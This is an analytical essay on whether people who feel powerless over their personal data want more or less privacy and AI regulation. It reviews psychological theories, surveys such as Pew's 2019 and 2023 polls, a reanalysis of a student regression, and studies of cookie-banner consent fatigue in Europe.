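The simplest reason to expect feeling powerless to raise demand for regulation is that people who cannot protect themselves want the state to do it, if they believe it can. People who cannot test their own drinking water, for example, want an inspector to test it. If this substitution explains demand, then among people equally worried about their data, those who feel less able to protect it should want more regulation. Their demand should also fall if they get a tool that works, such as software that reliably blocks tracking. No such tool protects anyone from a cyberattack carried out with a frontier model, so substitution should be stronger for AI oversight than for privacy rules.

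People who feel they have less control over their lives tend to be slightly more favourable to government intervention in the economy. Pitlik and Rode (2016), in *Individualistic Values, Institutional Trust, and Interventionist Attitudes*, analysed answers that about 309,000 people in 99 countries gave between 1990 and 2013. Respondents who rated their control over how their lives turned out at 7 or more out of 10 were less favourable to intervention than everyone else by 0.11 standard deviations, slightly less than the gap between women and men. This is only a correlation. Supporting "intervention" here also meant believing that the government should provide for people and own businesses and that competition is harmful, which is different from wanting rules for companies.

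Substitution also requires people to believe that the state would do the job well, and the results fit this part of the explanation less well. People with more confidence in state institutions did want more intervention. But if powerless people were turning to a state they trusted, the link between low felt control and wanting intervention should be strongest among those who trust the state. Pitlik and Rode's estimates imply the reverse. The gap in support associated with felt control is about 0.07 standard deviations among people who trust the state much more than companies, and about 0.13 among those who trust companies much more. Perhaps people who trust the state want it to intervene whether or not they feel in control.

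### Looking for order

Compensatory control theory also predicts that powerless people will turn to government, but for a different reason. *God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) proposed that people support governments and religions partly to cope with a loss of control over their own lives. In the theory's current form, described in *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a review that Kay co-wrote, people need to believe that the world is orderly, and feeling in control helps them believe it. When they lose that feeling, they rely on something outside themselves that seems to keep events in order.

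Unlike substitution, this mechanism does not require the authority to solve the problem that made the person feel powerless. Someone who feels powerless because her landlord is evicting her could become more supportive of an AI regulator.

The 2008 paper reported five studies. Data from 67 nations linked lower felt control to more support for governmental control. In three experiments, lowering people's sense of control increased either their belief in a controlling God or their defence of the social and political system. In the last experiment, participants overestimated their own control after the researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of outside systems.

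The best-known experiment failed to replicate when a team that included Kay repeated it with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018, *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*). The original had nine people per group. Participants wrote about a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none, then rated how far God or some other nonhuman entity controls what happens. The groups' average ratings differed by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, in opposite directions in the two countries. The data favoured "no effect" by about 5 to 1 in the Netherlands and 11 to 1 in the United States.

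This result counts against the method more clearly than against the theory. Recalling an uncontrollable event did not make people feel less in control of their lives, so the experiment never produced the powerlessness whose effects it was meant to measure. That is unsurprising, since one participant's example was a neighbour who quietly paid for dinner. The original study used the same exercise, so its positive result is hard to trust too.

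Other attempts have also failed. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments on outcomes such as magical thinking and conspiracy beliefs and found no overall effect of threatening people's control. They also re-ran an earlier meta-analysis and found strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. Correcting for this bias reduced the average effect to a correlation of about 0.19, according to Hoogeveen and colleagues. None of these failures bears directly on the two 2008 studies about government.

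Correlations have held up somewhat better. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed slightly more in a controlling God, but Dutch people who felt this way did not. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that the Dutch may look to government or science instead. That would support the prediction about regulation, but they did not test this explanation.

Even if the theory is right, feeling powerless may not raise demand for *new* rules. Someone who copes by defending the existing system may decide that its current rules are adequate. She could also find order outside government. Goode, Keefer and Molina, in *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, found that Americans believed more firmly that hard work guarantees success after a threat to their sense of control. Gibbs and colleagues cite experiments in which people under such a threat preferred market relationships to communal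 ones. Kay also told Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, that people who see their government as unstable may turn to God. A person who feels powerless about AI might therefore trust competition to punish careless developers, and want no regulator.

### Blaming companies

A resigned person may also become angry. If she thinks companies took away her control and profit from doing so, she may want the government to restrain them even if she regains none. Blame therefore predicts support for large fines for past conduct and other measures that substitution would not lead people to support. Resigned people who hold companies responsible should favour these measures more than those who blame themselves. Notice and consent may weaken this mechanism by shifting blame to the individual.

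Pitlik and Rode's results suggest that distrust of companies matters at least as much as trust in the state. In one analysis, people with full confidence in major companies wanted 0.33 standard deviations less intervention than people with none, while full confidence in the state raised support by 0.19 standard deviations. In another, both differences were about 0.28.

But people may direct their anger at someone else. *Political change as group-based control* (Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments run in Spain and France after the 2008 financial crisis. In four of them, participants reminded of their lack of control gave less support to the main traditional conservative party.

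The first experiment took place a week before the 2015 regional election in Andalusia. Some of the 146 participants read that experts thought the economic crisis was uncontrollable and listed two effects that nobody could control. The others read that experts thought it was controllable and listed two effects that people could control. Support for the conservative Partido Popular averaged 10 points out of 100 in the first group and 23 in the second. The first group also defended the political system less, the opposite of what compensatory control theory predicts.

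This evidence is modest because the first group did not differ significantly from a third group that had read about sport, and the exercise again did not change how much control people said they had. No other party gained or lost significant support. If the result is right, though, people who feel powerless may turn against the established parties, whose votes any AI law would probably need.

### Learned helplessness

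The most famous argument that powerlessness lowers demand for regulation comes from experiments on dogs. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but nothing it did could stop them. A third group received no shocks. The researchers later put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier, and most dogs from the second group failed to learn to escape. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reviewed the evidence that uncontrollable events reduce motivation, and proposed that the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered and expected the same in new situations.

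Applied to privacy, the theory would explain how a person whose refusals never stop the tracking might also give up on politics, and not bother to complain to a regulator even though a complaint might work. This assumes that giving up in one setting carries over to a very different one. If it does, people who have more often failed to protect themselves should be less politically active than similar people who have failed less often.

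The theory's originators have since reversed a central part of it. Seligman helped to reformulate it for humans in 1978, with Lyn Abramson and John Teasdale. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) argue from studies of rats that passivity is not learned. Prolonged bad experiences cause it directly, by strongly activating brainstem cells that release serotonin. Animals can instead learn that they have control, and a circuit in the front of the brain then damps down the response. Rats that had been able to stop shocks in adolescence were protected against the effects of uncontrollable shocks as adults.

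The two accounts point to different remedies. On the old account, each useless cookie banner teaches people that they are powerless, and someone would have to undo that lesson. On the new one, people lack experience of getting results, so a few visible successes, such as a complaint that made a company delete data, might do more than removing banners. In rats, control was protective only when the animal acted deliberately to get a result, not out of habit. By analogy, clicking "reject" hundreds of times without looking would do little for a person's sense of control.

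But the analogy is loose. Cookie banners are not painful. The helplessness that Seligman and Maier produced in animals wore off within two or three days, whereas some of the Chinese smartphone users Meng and colleagues studied took years to give up and then stayed resigned. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a critical review, calls the evidence for the revision insufficient.

### Expecting government to fail too

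People can also lose faith in government itself. Those with low external political efficacy agree with statements such as "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". A law helps only if officials listen and can make companies obey, so people who doubt both will expect little from it. Low external efficacy should therefore reduce their confidence that rules would work, and their willingness to act, more than it reduces their desire for rules.

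Feeling powerless could also change whether people want regulation. Pitlik and Rode summarise earlier work by Pitlik and Kouba, who argued that people without confidence in companies want more regulation, but that people without confidence in policymakers prefer self-regulation or no intervention. Many people distrust both. For them, blame raises demand for regulation and low efficacy lowers it, and which effect is stronger probably depends on whom they distrust more.

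### When the state is the watcher

These arguments mostly assume that companies collect the data and the government could restrain them. *Disentangling the relation among trust, efficacy and privacy management* (Liu, Skoric and Li, 2023) examines a case in Hong Kong where the government collected the data. The researchers surveyed residents online in February 2021, eight months after the National Security Law took effect and three months after the government launched a contact-tracing app. The 910 people in the analysis rated how far they agreed that, during the pandemic, governments could legitimately retrieve personal data automatically and should have full access to private companies' data. Their average rating was 3.4 on a seven-point scale.

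In a study by Liu and colleagues, people who felt they had no choice over the government's collection of their data supported surveillance slightly more. Each extra point of agreement that they had no choice went with about 0.1 points more support, after adjusting for political trust, fear of infection and other factors. Trust that the government would handle the data properly was over four times as strongly associated with support. People who worried more about disclosing data online were no more opposed to surveillance.

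People who felt powerless may have come to accept surveillance, as the pessimists would expect. Or supporters of surveillance may have accurately reported that they were powerless, without minding it. Some of the link could also come from people who tend to agree with whatever a survey states, since agreeing counted as powerlessness on one question and as support on the others. A single round of answers cannot show which explanation is right.

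The survey also connects political and personal powerlessness. People with higher external efficacy felt they had more choice over what the government collected, and people who felt competent in politics (internal efficacy) supported surveillance less. Liu and colleagues had expected external efficacy to raise support for surveillance but found no direct link.

Hong Kong in 2021 was an unusual place to ask about government, and the survey was about pandemic measures, not AI. But it does show that substitution has a limit, since people have little reason to ask the state for protection from itself. The same problem would arise if a government that used AI to monitor its citizens also oversaw AI.

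### Taking surveillance for granted

Feeling powerless can also lower demand for regulation through what Dencik and Cable call "surveillance realism". On this account, people who dislike tracking don't call for a ban because they no longer imagine a world without it. The phrase echoes "capitalist realism", the critic Mark Fisher's term for the sense that there is no alternative to capitalism.

This mechanism is hard to detect with an ordinary poll, because asking about a proposed law gives respondents the alternative they had stopped imagining. A better test would be to ask half of a sample an open question about what, if anything, should change, and ask the other half whether they support a specific law. If surveillance realism is correct, resigned people should rarely suggest rules themselves but readily support rules that others propose.

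The evidence on whether people stop objecting to data collection as they get used to it is mixed. Nearly all of Turow and colleagues' respondents still wanted control over their data, which suggests that they had not stopped objecting. But the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society lists a study by Yuner Zhu of compulsory location labels on the Chinese platform Weibo, which examines how prolonged surveillance fosters privacy cynicism. General-purpose AI is much newer than online tracking, so people have had less time to get used to it. If familiarity reduces objections to AI too, support for AI oversight should weaken over the years, even if people's opinion of the companies does not improve.

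### Companies that gain from resignation

Draper and Turow argue that companies benefit from the helplessness their own practices encourage. A customer who thinks resistance is pointless keeps handing over her data. If she also stops pressing for new laws, the companies benefit from that too.

Companies could cause resignation without intending to. For example, a company might keep a confusing settings page because it leads more people to leave tracking on. Aynne Kokas extends the idea to lawmaking in an article that the Nordic Centre also lists, which discusses how gaps in American digital policy perpetuate resignation. If resigned people then demand less regulation, the gaps stay open and the resignation continues.

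Both links in the argument need evidence. Data breaches and news reports might make people resigned regardless of interface design, and resigned people might press for laws as hard as anyone else. Researchers could test both links at once by giving one group of users clear controls that visibly work, leaving another group with the usual controls, and measuring both groups' resignation and political activity months later.

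Corporate cultivation of resignation could also backfire. A person who learns that companies benefit from her helplessness has someone to blame, and she would then see her resignation as a reason for regulation. Exposing the practice would therefore raise demand for it.

### How both can happen at once

If the man on the recipe site wants strict AI rules but expects little from them and never votes on the issue, he fits both sets of arguments. Blame could explain why he wants the rules, and low external efficacy could explain why he does nothing to get them.

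Substitution, compensatory control and blame probably affect mainly whether people support regulation. Helplessness, low external efficacy, surveillance realism and corporate cultivation probably affect mainly how strongly they support it, how confident they are that rules would work, and whether they act. A large majority in favor of AI oversight would therefore not be evidence against the arguments that powerlessness lowers demand, nor would a lack of protests be evidence against the arguments that it raises demand.

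The two sets of arguments do not divide perfectly. Compensatory control could make people content with existing rules, surveillance realism could stop them wanting rules at all, and distrust of policymakers could turn them against any intervention. The two sets conflict most directly over confidence in government, so a survey that measures only powerlessness over data cannot distinguish between them.

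| Mechanism | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Among equally worried people, those less able to protect themselves want more regulation, and want less of it once they have a tool that works | Demand is the same whatever people can do for themselves |
| Compensatory control | Losing control in any part of life raises support for outside authority, including an AI regulator | An experiment that does lower felt control leaves support unchanged |
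| Blame | Resigned people who hold companies responsible favour penalties more than those who blame themselves | Whom people blame makes no difference to the measures they support |
| Learned helplessness | People whose attempts at self-protection failed are less active in politics than similar people | They complain, vote and organise as much as others |
| Low external efficacy | Resigned people who think government unresponsive want rules but doubt that they would work, and rarely act | They are as confident and active as people who think government responsive |
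| Surveillance realism | Resigned people seldom suggest rules unprompted but support specific ones when offered them | They suggest rules as often as anyone else |
| Corporate cultivation | Clear controls that work make people less resigned and more willing to press for change | Resignation and political activity stay the same after the controls improve |

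## Do people who feel powerless about their data want more regulation or less?

Americans who feel they have little control over their data are somewhat more likely than others to want the government to regulate what companies do with it. The most direct evidence is a June 2019 Pew survey, which can show correlation but not causation. More recent and better-known national totals show that most people who feel powerless want regulation, but not whether they want it more than other people do.

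### What the national totals show

In the 2022 survey by Turow and colleagues, 79 percent of American internet users said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information. Fifty-three percent called it very urgent, and 6 percent said it was not at all urgent. Pew instead asked whether there should be more, less, or about the same amount of government regulation of what companies can do with customers' information. *Americans and Privacy* (Auxier, Rainie and colleagues, 2019) reported that 75 percent wanted more that year. In 2023, McClain and colleagues found that 72 percent wanted more, 18 percent wanted the same amount and 7 percent wanted less.

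In the 2022 survey, most resigned Americans wanted the government to act. Of all respondents, 74 percent were resigned and 21 percent did not call regulation urgent. Even if everyone in that 21 percent was resigned, that would leave 53 percent of the sample both resigned and in favour of urgent regulation, or about 72 percent of the resigned. (By coincidence, 53 percent is also the share who said "very urgent".)

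The same totals are compatible with resigned people being keener on regulation than everyone else, less keen, or no different:

| If the overlap between the two groups is | Resigned people who say "urgent" | Other people who say "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| as small as possible | 72% | 100% |
| what chance would produce | 79% | 79% |
| as large as possible | 100% | 19% |

Turow and colleagues asked the same people both questions, so a cross-tabulation of the answers would show which row of the table is closest to the truth. They write that it is "not surprising" that Americans want federal help, given how resigned, uninformed and mistrustful they are. That is plausible, but the totals would be the same if resigned people were the least enthusiastic about regulation, as in the first row.

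A later poll has the same problem. In *Americans Want the Right to Control Their Online Data*, Bell and Theodule report an Ipsos poll of 1,024 adults for the Project Liberty Institute, which promotes changes in how technology is governed. In November 2024, 70 percent felt they had little or no control over the data that companies such as search engines and shopping sites collect, and 90 percent supported a national privacy law. At least 86 percent of the people who felt powerless must therefore have supported the law, but so must at least two thirds of the rest. Such high overall support limits how much the two groups can differ.

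The 90 percent figure probably also overstates how many people want new rules. Respondents could support or oppose the law, whereas Pew let people say that the current amount of regulation was about right, and 18 percent said so in 2023.

### Comparing individuals

Researchers have to compare individuals' answers to find out whether people who feel powerless differ from others. In a student course project, Detter (2022) did this with Pew's 2019 data, using the 1,993 people who had answered every question in the analysis.

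People who felt powerless about their data were more likely to want more regulation. Of the 1,276 people who thought it was impossible to go about daily life without companies collecting data about them, 1,038 wanted more regulation (81.4 percent), compared with 520 of the 717 who thought it was possible (72.5 percent). Among people who said they had very little or no control over the data companies collect about them, 80.1 percent wanted more regulation, compared with 68.5 percent of those who said they had some or a great deal.

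Some of these gaps could come from other differences between the groups, such as education or politics, which Detter's regression adjusts for. It reports results as odds, meaning the number of people who want more regulation divided by the number who don't. Before adjustment, the odds were about 4.4 to 1 among people who thought data collection was inevitable and 2.6 to 1 among the rest, an odds ratio of 1.65. After adjusting for age, education, party, ideology, felt control, attention to privacy news and understanding of what companies do, the ratio falls to about 1.42, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 1.8. In a group where 72.5 percent would otherwise want more regulation, that ratio would raise the share to 79 percent.

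The larger groups differ in how much regulation they want. After the regression's adjustments, the odds of wanting more regulation were about 1.8 times as high among people who felt they had very little control over their data as among those who felt they had some. This difference is clearer than those in the regression's own estimates for felt control, none of which is statistically significant. Those estimates compare each group with the 60 people who felt they had a great deal of control, and a group that small is a poor baseline.

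Feeling powerless does not seem to make people give up on regulation. Seventy-nine percent of those who felt they had no control at all over their data wanted more regulation, compared with 80.7 percent of those who felt they had very little, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Support was much lower among people who did not follow privacy news at all (61 percent) and those who said they understood nothing about what companies do with their data (70 percent).

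The link with felt control is about as strong as the link with party:

| Characteristic | Group more in favour | Group less in favour | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Very liberal, 88.3% | Very conservative, 60.6% | 27.7 |
| Follows privacy news | Very closely, 82.9% | Not at all closely, 61.2% | 21.7 |
| Party, including leaners | Democrats, 83.3% | Republicans, 71.6% | 11.7 |
| Felt control | Very little or none, 80.1% | Some or a great deal, 68.5% | 11.6 |
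| Data collection in daily life | Inevitable, 81.4% | Avoidable, 72.5% | 8.8 |
| Age | 65 or older, 82.0% | 18 to 29, 73.2% | 8.8 |
| Education | College degree, 81.5% | High school or less, 74.2% | 7.2 |

Ideology and attention to the news look especially important partly because those rows compare small groups at opposite ends of a scale. Detter's regression explains only about 7 percent of the variation in people's answers, so most of the reasons people differ on whether they want more regulation lie outside it.

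Powerlessness is not the main reason regulation is popular. More than two thirds of the people who felt they had some or a great deal of control over their data wanted more regulation. If everyone in the sample had answered as they did, support would have been about 69 percent instead of 78 percent, which is still a large majority.

Trends in the national totals can't settle whether feeling powerless makes people want more regulation or less. The share of Americans who felt they had little or no control over companies' data collection fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in 2023, while the share who wanted more regulation fell from 75 to 72 percent. Both shares fell, as one would expect if powerlessness raised demand for regulation. But support for more regulation is 11.6 points higher among people who feel powerless than among those who don't, so an eight-point fall in powerlessness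 would lower overall support by only about one point, which is too small for two surveys of this size to detect.

### The model's reversed sign

Detter misread the regression as showing that resignation reduces support for regulation. The statistical software treated the answer "more regulation" as the baseline and predicted the other answer, "not more regulation". A negative number in the results therefore means that a group was more likely to want more regulation, and the number for people who thought data collection was inevitable is −0.35.

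The results for ideology show that this is the right way to read the model. In the raw counts, 88 percent of very liberal people wanted more regulation, compared with 61 percent of very conservative people. The coefficient for very liberal people, relative to very conservative people, is −1.27. On Detter's reading, this would mean that very liberal people were much less likely to want regulation than otherwise similar very conservative people, but the model's adjustments could not plausibly reverse the gap in the raw counts. Democrats also have a negative coefficient, although they favoured regulation more than Republicans did.

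Detter's text gets one result right, that people who follow privacy news more closely are more supportive, but only because two mistakes cancel out. The positive numbers in those rows are for people who follow the news *less* closely, and a positive number means less support.

The correction changes the answer to one of Detter's hypotheses. Detter expected that resigned people probably would not be more supportive of regulation, because they lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate large technology companies. The misread regression seemed to show that they were less supportive than others. Read correctly, the regression counts against the hypothesis.

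### How far to trust the 2019 comparison

Detter's sample is less than half of the 4,272 adults Pew surveyed. Pew randomly assigned respondents to questions about data collection by either companies or the government, and Detter used only those asked about companies, which probably explains most of the difference. A random split does not bias the results, and Detter's sample is about 93 percent of the size expected from half of Pew's.

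Detter also did not weight the answers to match the population, and college graduates make up 39 percent of the sample. The distortion looks modest, since 78 percent of the unweighted sample wanted more regulation and 83 percent felt they had little or no control, compared with 75 and 81 percent in Pew's weighted results. The regression also adjusts for education. Weighting might shrink the gaps or widen them by a point or two, but would probably not reverse them.

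A more serious problem is that the question about daily life does not measure resignation. Someone who doesn't mind companies collecting her data can still reasonably believe that she cannot avoid it. Turow and colleagues' test would exclude her, because it requires people to want control. If people like her are less interested in regulation, including them makes the gap smaller, and a proper measure of resignation would show a larger one. The question does have the advantage of asking people to choose between "yes, it is possible" and "no, it is not possible", so a habit of agreeing with statements cannot have created the link, as it might have in the Hong Kong survey by Liu and colleagues.

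The analysis also doesn't control for how worried people were. Worry about data might make someone feel less in control of it and also want more regulation, even if neither causes the other. Pew asked about worry in the same survey, and 79 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about how companies use their data. That question could easily be added to the regression. Without it, the analysis cannot test the prediction that among equally worried people, those less able to protect themselves want more regulation.

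This evidence comes from one country in one month, and from a course project that no journal reviewed. But the raw counts are easy to check, and the direction of the link agrees with Pitlik and Rode's finding that people with less control over their lives are slightly more favourable to government intervention in the economy.

### Doubting the government and wanting rules anyway

Many Americans who lack faith in government still want more regulation, though Detter expects resigned people not to want it because they lack that faith. In 2019, 75 percent of Americans were not confident that the government would hold companies accountable for misusing data, according to Auxier and colleagues. Since 75 percent also wanted more regulation, at least half of all adults must have held both views, which is at least two thirds of those who wanted more regulation. In 2023, 71 percent had little or no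 trust that the government would hold the leaders of social media companies accountable, and this group must have included at least 60 percent of the people who wanted more regulation.

So most supporters wanted stricter rules despite their doubts about enforcement, and those doubts may even be one of their reasons. Someone who thinks companies get away with misusing data could blame weak laws and want stronger ones. They could also blame timid officials, in which case a new law would do little to reassure them. Neither survey included a question that distinguishes these two views.

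Fear of government data collection has not reduced support for regulation much either. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of Republicans who worried about how the government uses their data rose from 63 to 77 percent, while the share who wanted more regulation of companies' use of data fell only from 70 to 68 percent. These are totals for different samples, so the Republicans who became more worried may have been the ones who turned against regulation. But if fear of the state made people reject it as a regulator, a 14-point rise in worry would probably have led to a larger fall in support. Republicans seem to have largely separated their worries about what the government collects from their views on what it should stop companies from doing.

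People who want "more regulation than now" are often unsure what regulation exists now. In 2023, 72 percent of Americans said they understood little or nothing about current privacy laws, up from 63 percent in 2019. In Turow and colleagues' quiz, only 24 percent knew that the federal government does not regulate the types of digital information companies collect about individuals, while 30 percent thought that it does and 45 percent did not know. Wanting more regulation is therefore good evidence that people are dissatisfied and willing to have the government step in, but weaker evidence that they would support any particular bill.

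### Young Europeans and the wish for control

The peer-reviewed paper *Perceived personal and societal data harms shape users' data control preferences* (Gagrčin, Toth and colleagues, *Internet Policy Review*, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,889 young people in six European Union countries. The more harm respondents thought data collection did to them personally, the less they wanted individual control over their data. The researchers had not expected this and suggested privacy resignation as the explanation. Respondents who saw more harm to society, especially to democracy, wanted both more individual control and more regulation.

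The respondents in the first result wanted fewer measures that rely on individual control, such as consent requests, so the result doesn't clearly show that resignation erodes support for oversight. Gagrčin and colleagues conclude that regulators who rely too heavily on tools like consent may fail, or even do harm, when people already feel harmed, which is an argument for a different kind of regulation.

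The survey also uses "resignation" differently from the American test, which would not count a young European who no longer wanted control as resigned. Gagrčin and colleagues inferred resignation from the pattern of answers, but other explanations also fit. Someone harmed by a data leak may have learned that settings and consent forms did nothing to prevent it, and may reasonably prefer other remedies.

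The second result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people want the state to protect their data instead of doing it themselves, because respondents who worried about society wanted more of both. Their motive seems closer to a political judgement about what data collection does to a country than to a feeling of personal helplessness. If this pattern holds more widely, how much harm people think AI does to everyone might predict their views on AI oversight better than their sense of control over their own data, since the risks people fear from AI are mostly shared.

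Comparisons between countries also suggest that powerlessness alone does not determine what people want from government. *Rethinking Privacy* (2017), a report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that people in Europe and the United States felt similarly powerless over their personal information but agreed less about what role regulation should play. Different political traditions could lead people with the same complaint to want different remedies, so the link in Pew's data might be weaker, stronger or absent elsewhere.

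### Does powerlessness cause the demand?

None of this evidence shows that feeling powerless makes people want regulation, because paying attention to privacy issues could cause both. In an older Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of people who had heard a lot about government surveillance programmes strongly agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use their information, compared with 37 percent of those who had heard little or nothing. In Detter's data, people who follow privacy news closely also want more regulation. News about data scandals may persuade the same readers that they have no control and that the law is too weak. The regression adjusts for how closely people follow such news, but a four-point scale cannot capture everything they have read.

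Support for regulation could also come before the feeling of powerlessness. Campaigners for privacy laws often tell people that they have lost control of their data, and someone who already supports a law has a reason to believe them.

The existence of a law could also affect how powerless people feel. *Effects of Individual Self-Protection, Industry Self-Regulation, and Government Regulation on Privacy Concerns* (Xu, Teo and colleagues, 2012) comes closest to testing this. In an experiment on location-based mobile services with 178 people in Singapore, the researchers varied self-protection tools, industry self-regulation and government legislation, then measured how much control people felt they had and how worried they were about their privacy. The results generally supported the researchers' theory that such protections reduce worry by making people feel more in control.

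*The Perception of Legal Privacy Protection*, a student thesis, offers similar evidence. People who learned about privacy laws during the study reported more control over their data than people who did not. If laws, or just knowing about them, make people feel less powerless, some of the link in Pew's data may exist because people who think current law protects them both feel in control and see no need for more regulation.

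Real laws may affect people's sense of control much less than the descriptions they read in a study. Bertelsmann Stiftung found that Europeans and Americans felt similarly powerless, although the European Union had had a general data protection law since the 1990s and the United States had none. Europeans might have felt even more powerless without the law, but it had not given them a noticeably greater sense of control than Americans had.

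Xu and colleagues measured worry, not support for regulation, but their experiment suggests that if a tool makes people feel more in control and therefore less worried, it may also make them less interested in new laws. A company could then weaken demand for regulation by giving its customers a reassuring page of privacy settings, even if the settings did little. The 11.6-point gap in Pew's data gives a rough upper limit to this effect in the United States, if the whole gap is causal and the settings page moves people from feeling little control to feeling some. Even with an effect that large, most of the reassured customers would still want more regulation.

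An experiment could test this by giving a random half of participants such settings and asking everyone afterwards how much regulation they want. A panel study could instead survey the same people over several years to see whether those who come to feel more powerless then want more regulation, or whether the change in opinion comes first. No published study appears to have done either for data regulation.

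## Does consent fatigue turn people against privacy rules?

Consent requests annoy people, but there is little evidence that the annoyance makes them want weaker privacy law. The best place to look is the European Union, where cookie banners exist because of the law. Since 2009 the ePrivacy Directive has required websites to get consent before storing anything on a visitor's device that is not strictly necessary. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set a stricter standard for what counts as consent. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report in *(Un)informed Consent* that the share of popular European websites displaying a cookie notice rose from 46 percent in January 2018 to 62 percent after the GDPR took effect. Nearly all the evidence in this section is about data privacy rather than AI.

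### Where the fatigue comes from

The European Commission's staff working document on the Digital Omnibus (2025) estimates that consent banners take the average internet user about one hour a year, or 334 million hours across the EU. It assumes that the average user visits 100 websites a month, meets a banner on 85 of them and spends 3.5 seconds on each, which comes to about 1,000 banners a year. The estimate is rough, since others put the time per banner at two to five seconds, and the calculation assumes that each of the 85 sites asks again every month.

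An hour a year is not much, so the time is probably not what bothers people most. They may mind the interruption more, or being asked a question when they doubt that the answer matters. Utz and colleagues surveyed visitors to a German shopping website about its cookie notice. Of the 61 who had clicked on it, 44 said that they did so because it annoyed them, 13 clicked out of habit and only 11 wanted to protect their privacy. (They could give more than one reason.)

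The survey also asked visitors what would happen if they clicked "decline". Of the 94 people who answered, 28 expected the site to shut them out, and 12 expected it to behave as if they had accepted. The first group misunderstood the choice, and the second felt the futility that goes with resignation. Because fewer than one in 250 eligible visitors took the survey, it shows that these beliefs exist but not how common they are.

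### What the design of a banner does

Utz and colleagues also ran three experiments on the same website between November 2018 and March 2019. They showed 82,890 visitors different versions of the cookie notice and recorded what each visitor clicked. The first experiment varied the notice's position. 37 percent of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom left corner, and 3 percent responded to a thin bar at the top.

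The second experiment varied the choices that notices offered. Some notices listed categories of cookies, such as marketing and analytics, with a box for each. Among visitors who responded to these notices, 84 percent accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, and 0.2 percent did when the boxes started empty. Cookiebot, which supplies cookie notices to websites, gave the researchers records of about three million decisions on 2,000 sites, where the corresponding figures were 99 percent and 6 percent.

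Neither figure is a good measure of what visitors wanted, because most of them left the boxes as they found them. The unticked boxes suggest that almost nobody wants tracking, yet people usually accepted everything on the neutral banner that Farronato and colleagues tested. Researchers can get nearly any acceptance rate from the same public by changing the consent form.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested the most common trick, making refusal take more clicks than acceptance by leaving the "reject all" button off the first page. Forty people installed a browser plug-in that showed them eight designs as they browsed. Leaving the button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20. The sample was small, but the results agree with the much larger German experiments.

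These designs also make people more tired. Someone who wants to refuse has to look for the button on a second page or give in, and she faces the same decision on the next site. Even honest notices take more time when they are detailed. In the German experiments, visitors took a median of 4 to 5 seconds to answer a simple notice and 7 to 8 seconds for one that listed categories or companies. European law requires consent to be specific and informed, so a site that follows the law carefully may take up more of its visitors' time than one that only offers "accept" and "reject".

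Most of the websites studied do not meet the legal requirements for consent. Nouwens and colleagues found that 11.8 percent of 680 British websites using one of the five leading consent tools met the minimal requirements. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) describes a later study in which fewer than 15 percent of the 10,000 most popular European websites had fully compliant banners. The samples and tests differ, so the two figures do not show whether compliance has improved. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a study in which 297 of 300 news sites used manipulative designs.

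### Who gets the blame

A rule that works through banners is politically vulnerable because people see the banners every day but seldom see the rule's benefits. The Commission's staff write that the benefits of the GDPR are hard to quantify because they are "not directly visible in the market". One of the few estimates they cite is that the regulation prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from poor cybersecurity. People don't notice the data breaches a law prevents, so they might blame the law for the banners and come to want less of it.

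If consent banners turn people against privacy rules, those people are only partly right to blame the law. The law doesn't require a banner on a website that stores only what it needs to work, such as a login or a shopping basket. Companies choose to track their visitors, and they often use banners that break the law by making refusal harder. They have an incentive to do this, since hiding the reject button can lead another fifth of visitors to consent. If visitors blame the EU for these banners, the law's reputation suffers while the companies still get the data.

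But the law deserves some of the blame. Bruegel points out that even fully compliant banners would tire people because there would still be so many. It also describes many of the national authorities responsible for policing banners as chronically short of resources. In a 2022 evaluation, only 3 of 30 authorities said the cookie rule worked well.

A Dutch survey provides the closest evidence on whether the irritation extends to the law itself. In *Data Protection or Data Frustration?*, Strycharz, Ausloos and Helberger (2020) surveyed 1,288 adults in July and August 2019, a little over a year after the GDPR took effect. The 1,021 who had heard of it rated four statements about it, for example that it made them angry, on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers measured "reactance", hostility towards a rule that seems to restrict one's freedom. Of these respondents, 590 (58 percent) scored above the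 midpoint of the scale, and the researchers concluded that the Dutch showed substantial reactance.

That probably overstates the hostility. Strycharz and colleagues describe the average score of 3.68 as slightly reactant, but the neutral answer on the scale from 1 to 7 is 4. They seem to have taken 3.5 as the midpoint. If so, the 590 would include anyone who gave the neutral answer to all four statements. The same respondents also found the law somewhat reasonable on average (4.39 out of 7).

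Banners were not the main reason for the hostility. Strycharz and colleagues asked the 590 to explain their views and sorted their 627 answers. The largest group (24 percent) objected that the law had been imposed on them. Another 14 percent complained about extra trouble at work, 13 percent said the law went too far, and 13 percent complained about its effect on their private lives. One teacher could no longer photograph pupils on a school trip, and others ran into the rules at sports clubs and libraries.

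Complaints about banners would mostly fall under inconvenience, anger or information overload, which together make up only 12 percent of the answers. Adding the people who said that the GDPR was everywhere raises this to 16 percent. Many of these complaints may not have been about banners, so 16 percent is closer to a maximum than an estimate. The figure is from 2019, and people have clicked through several more years of banners since.

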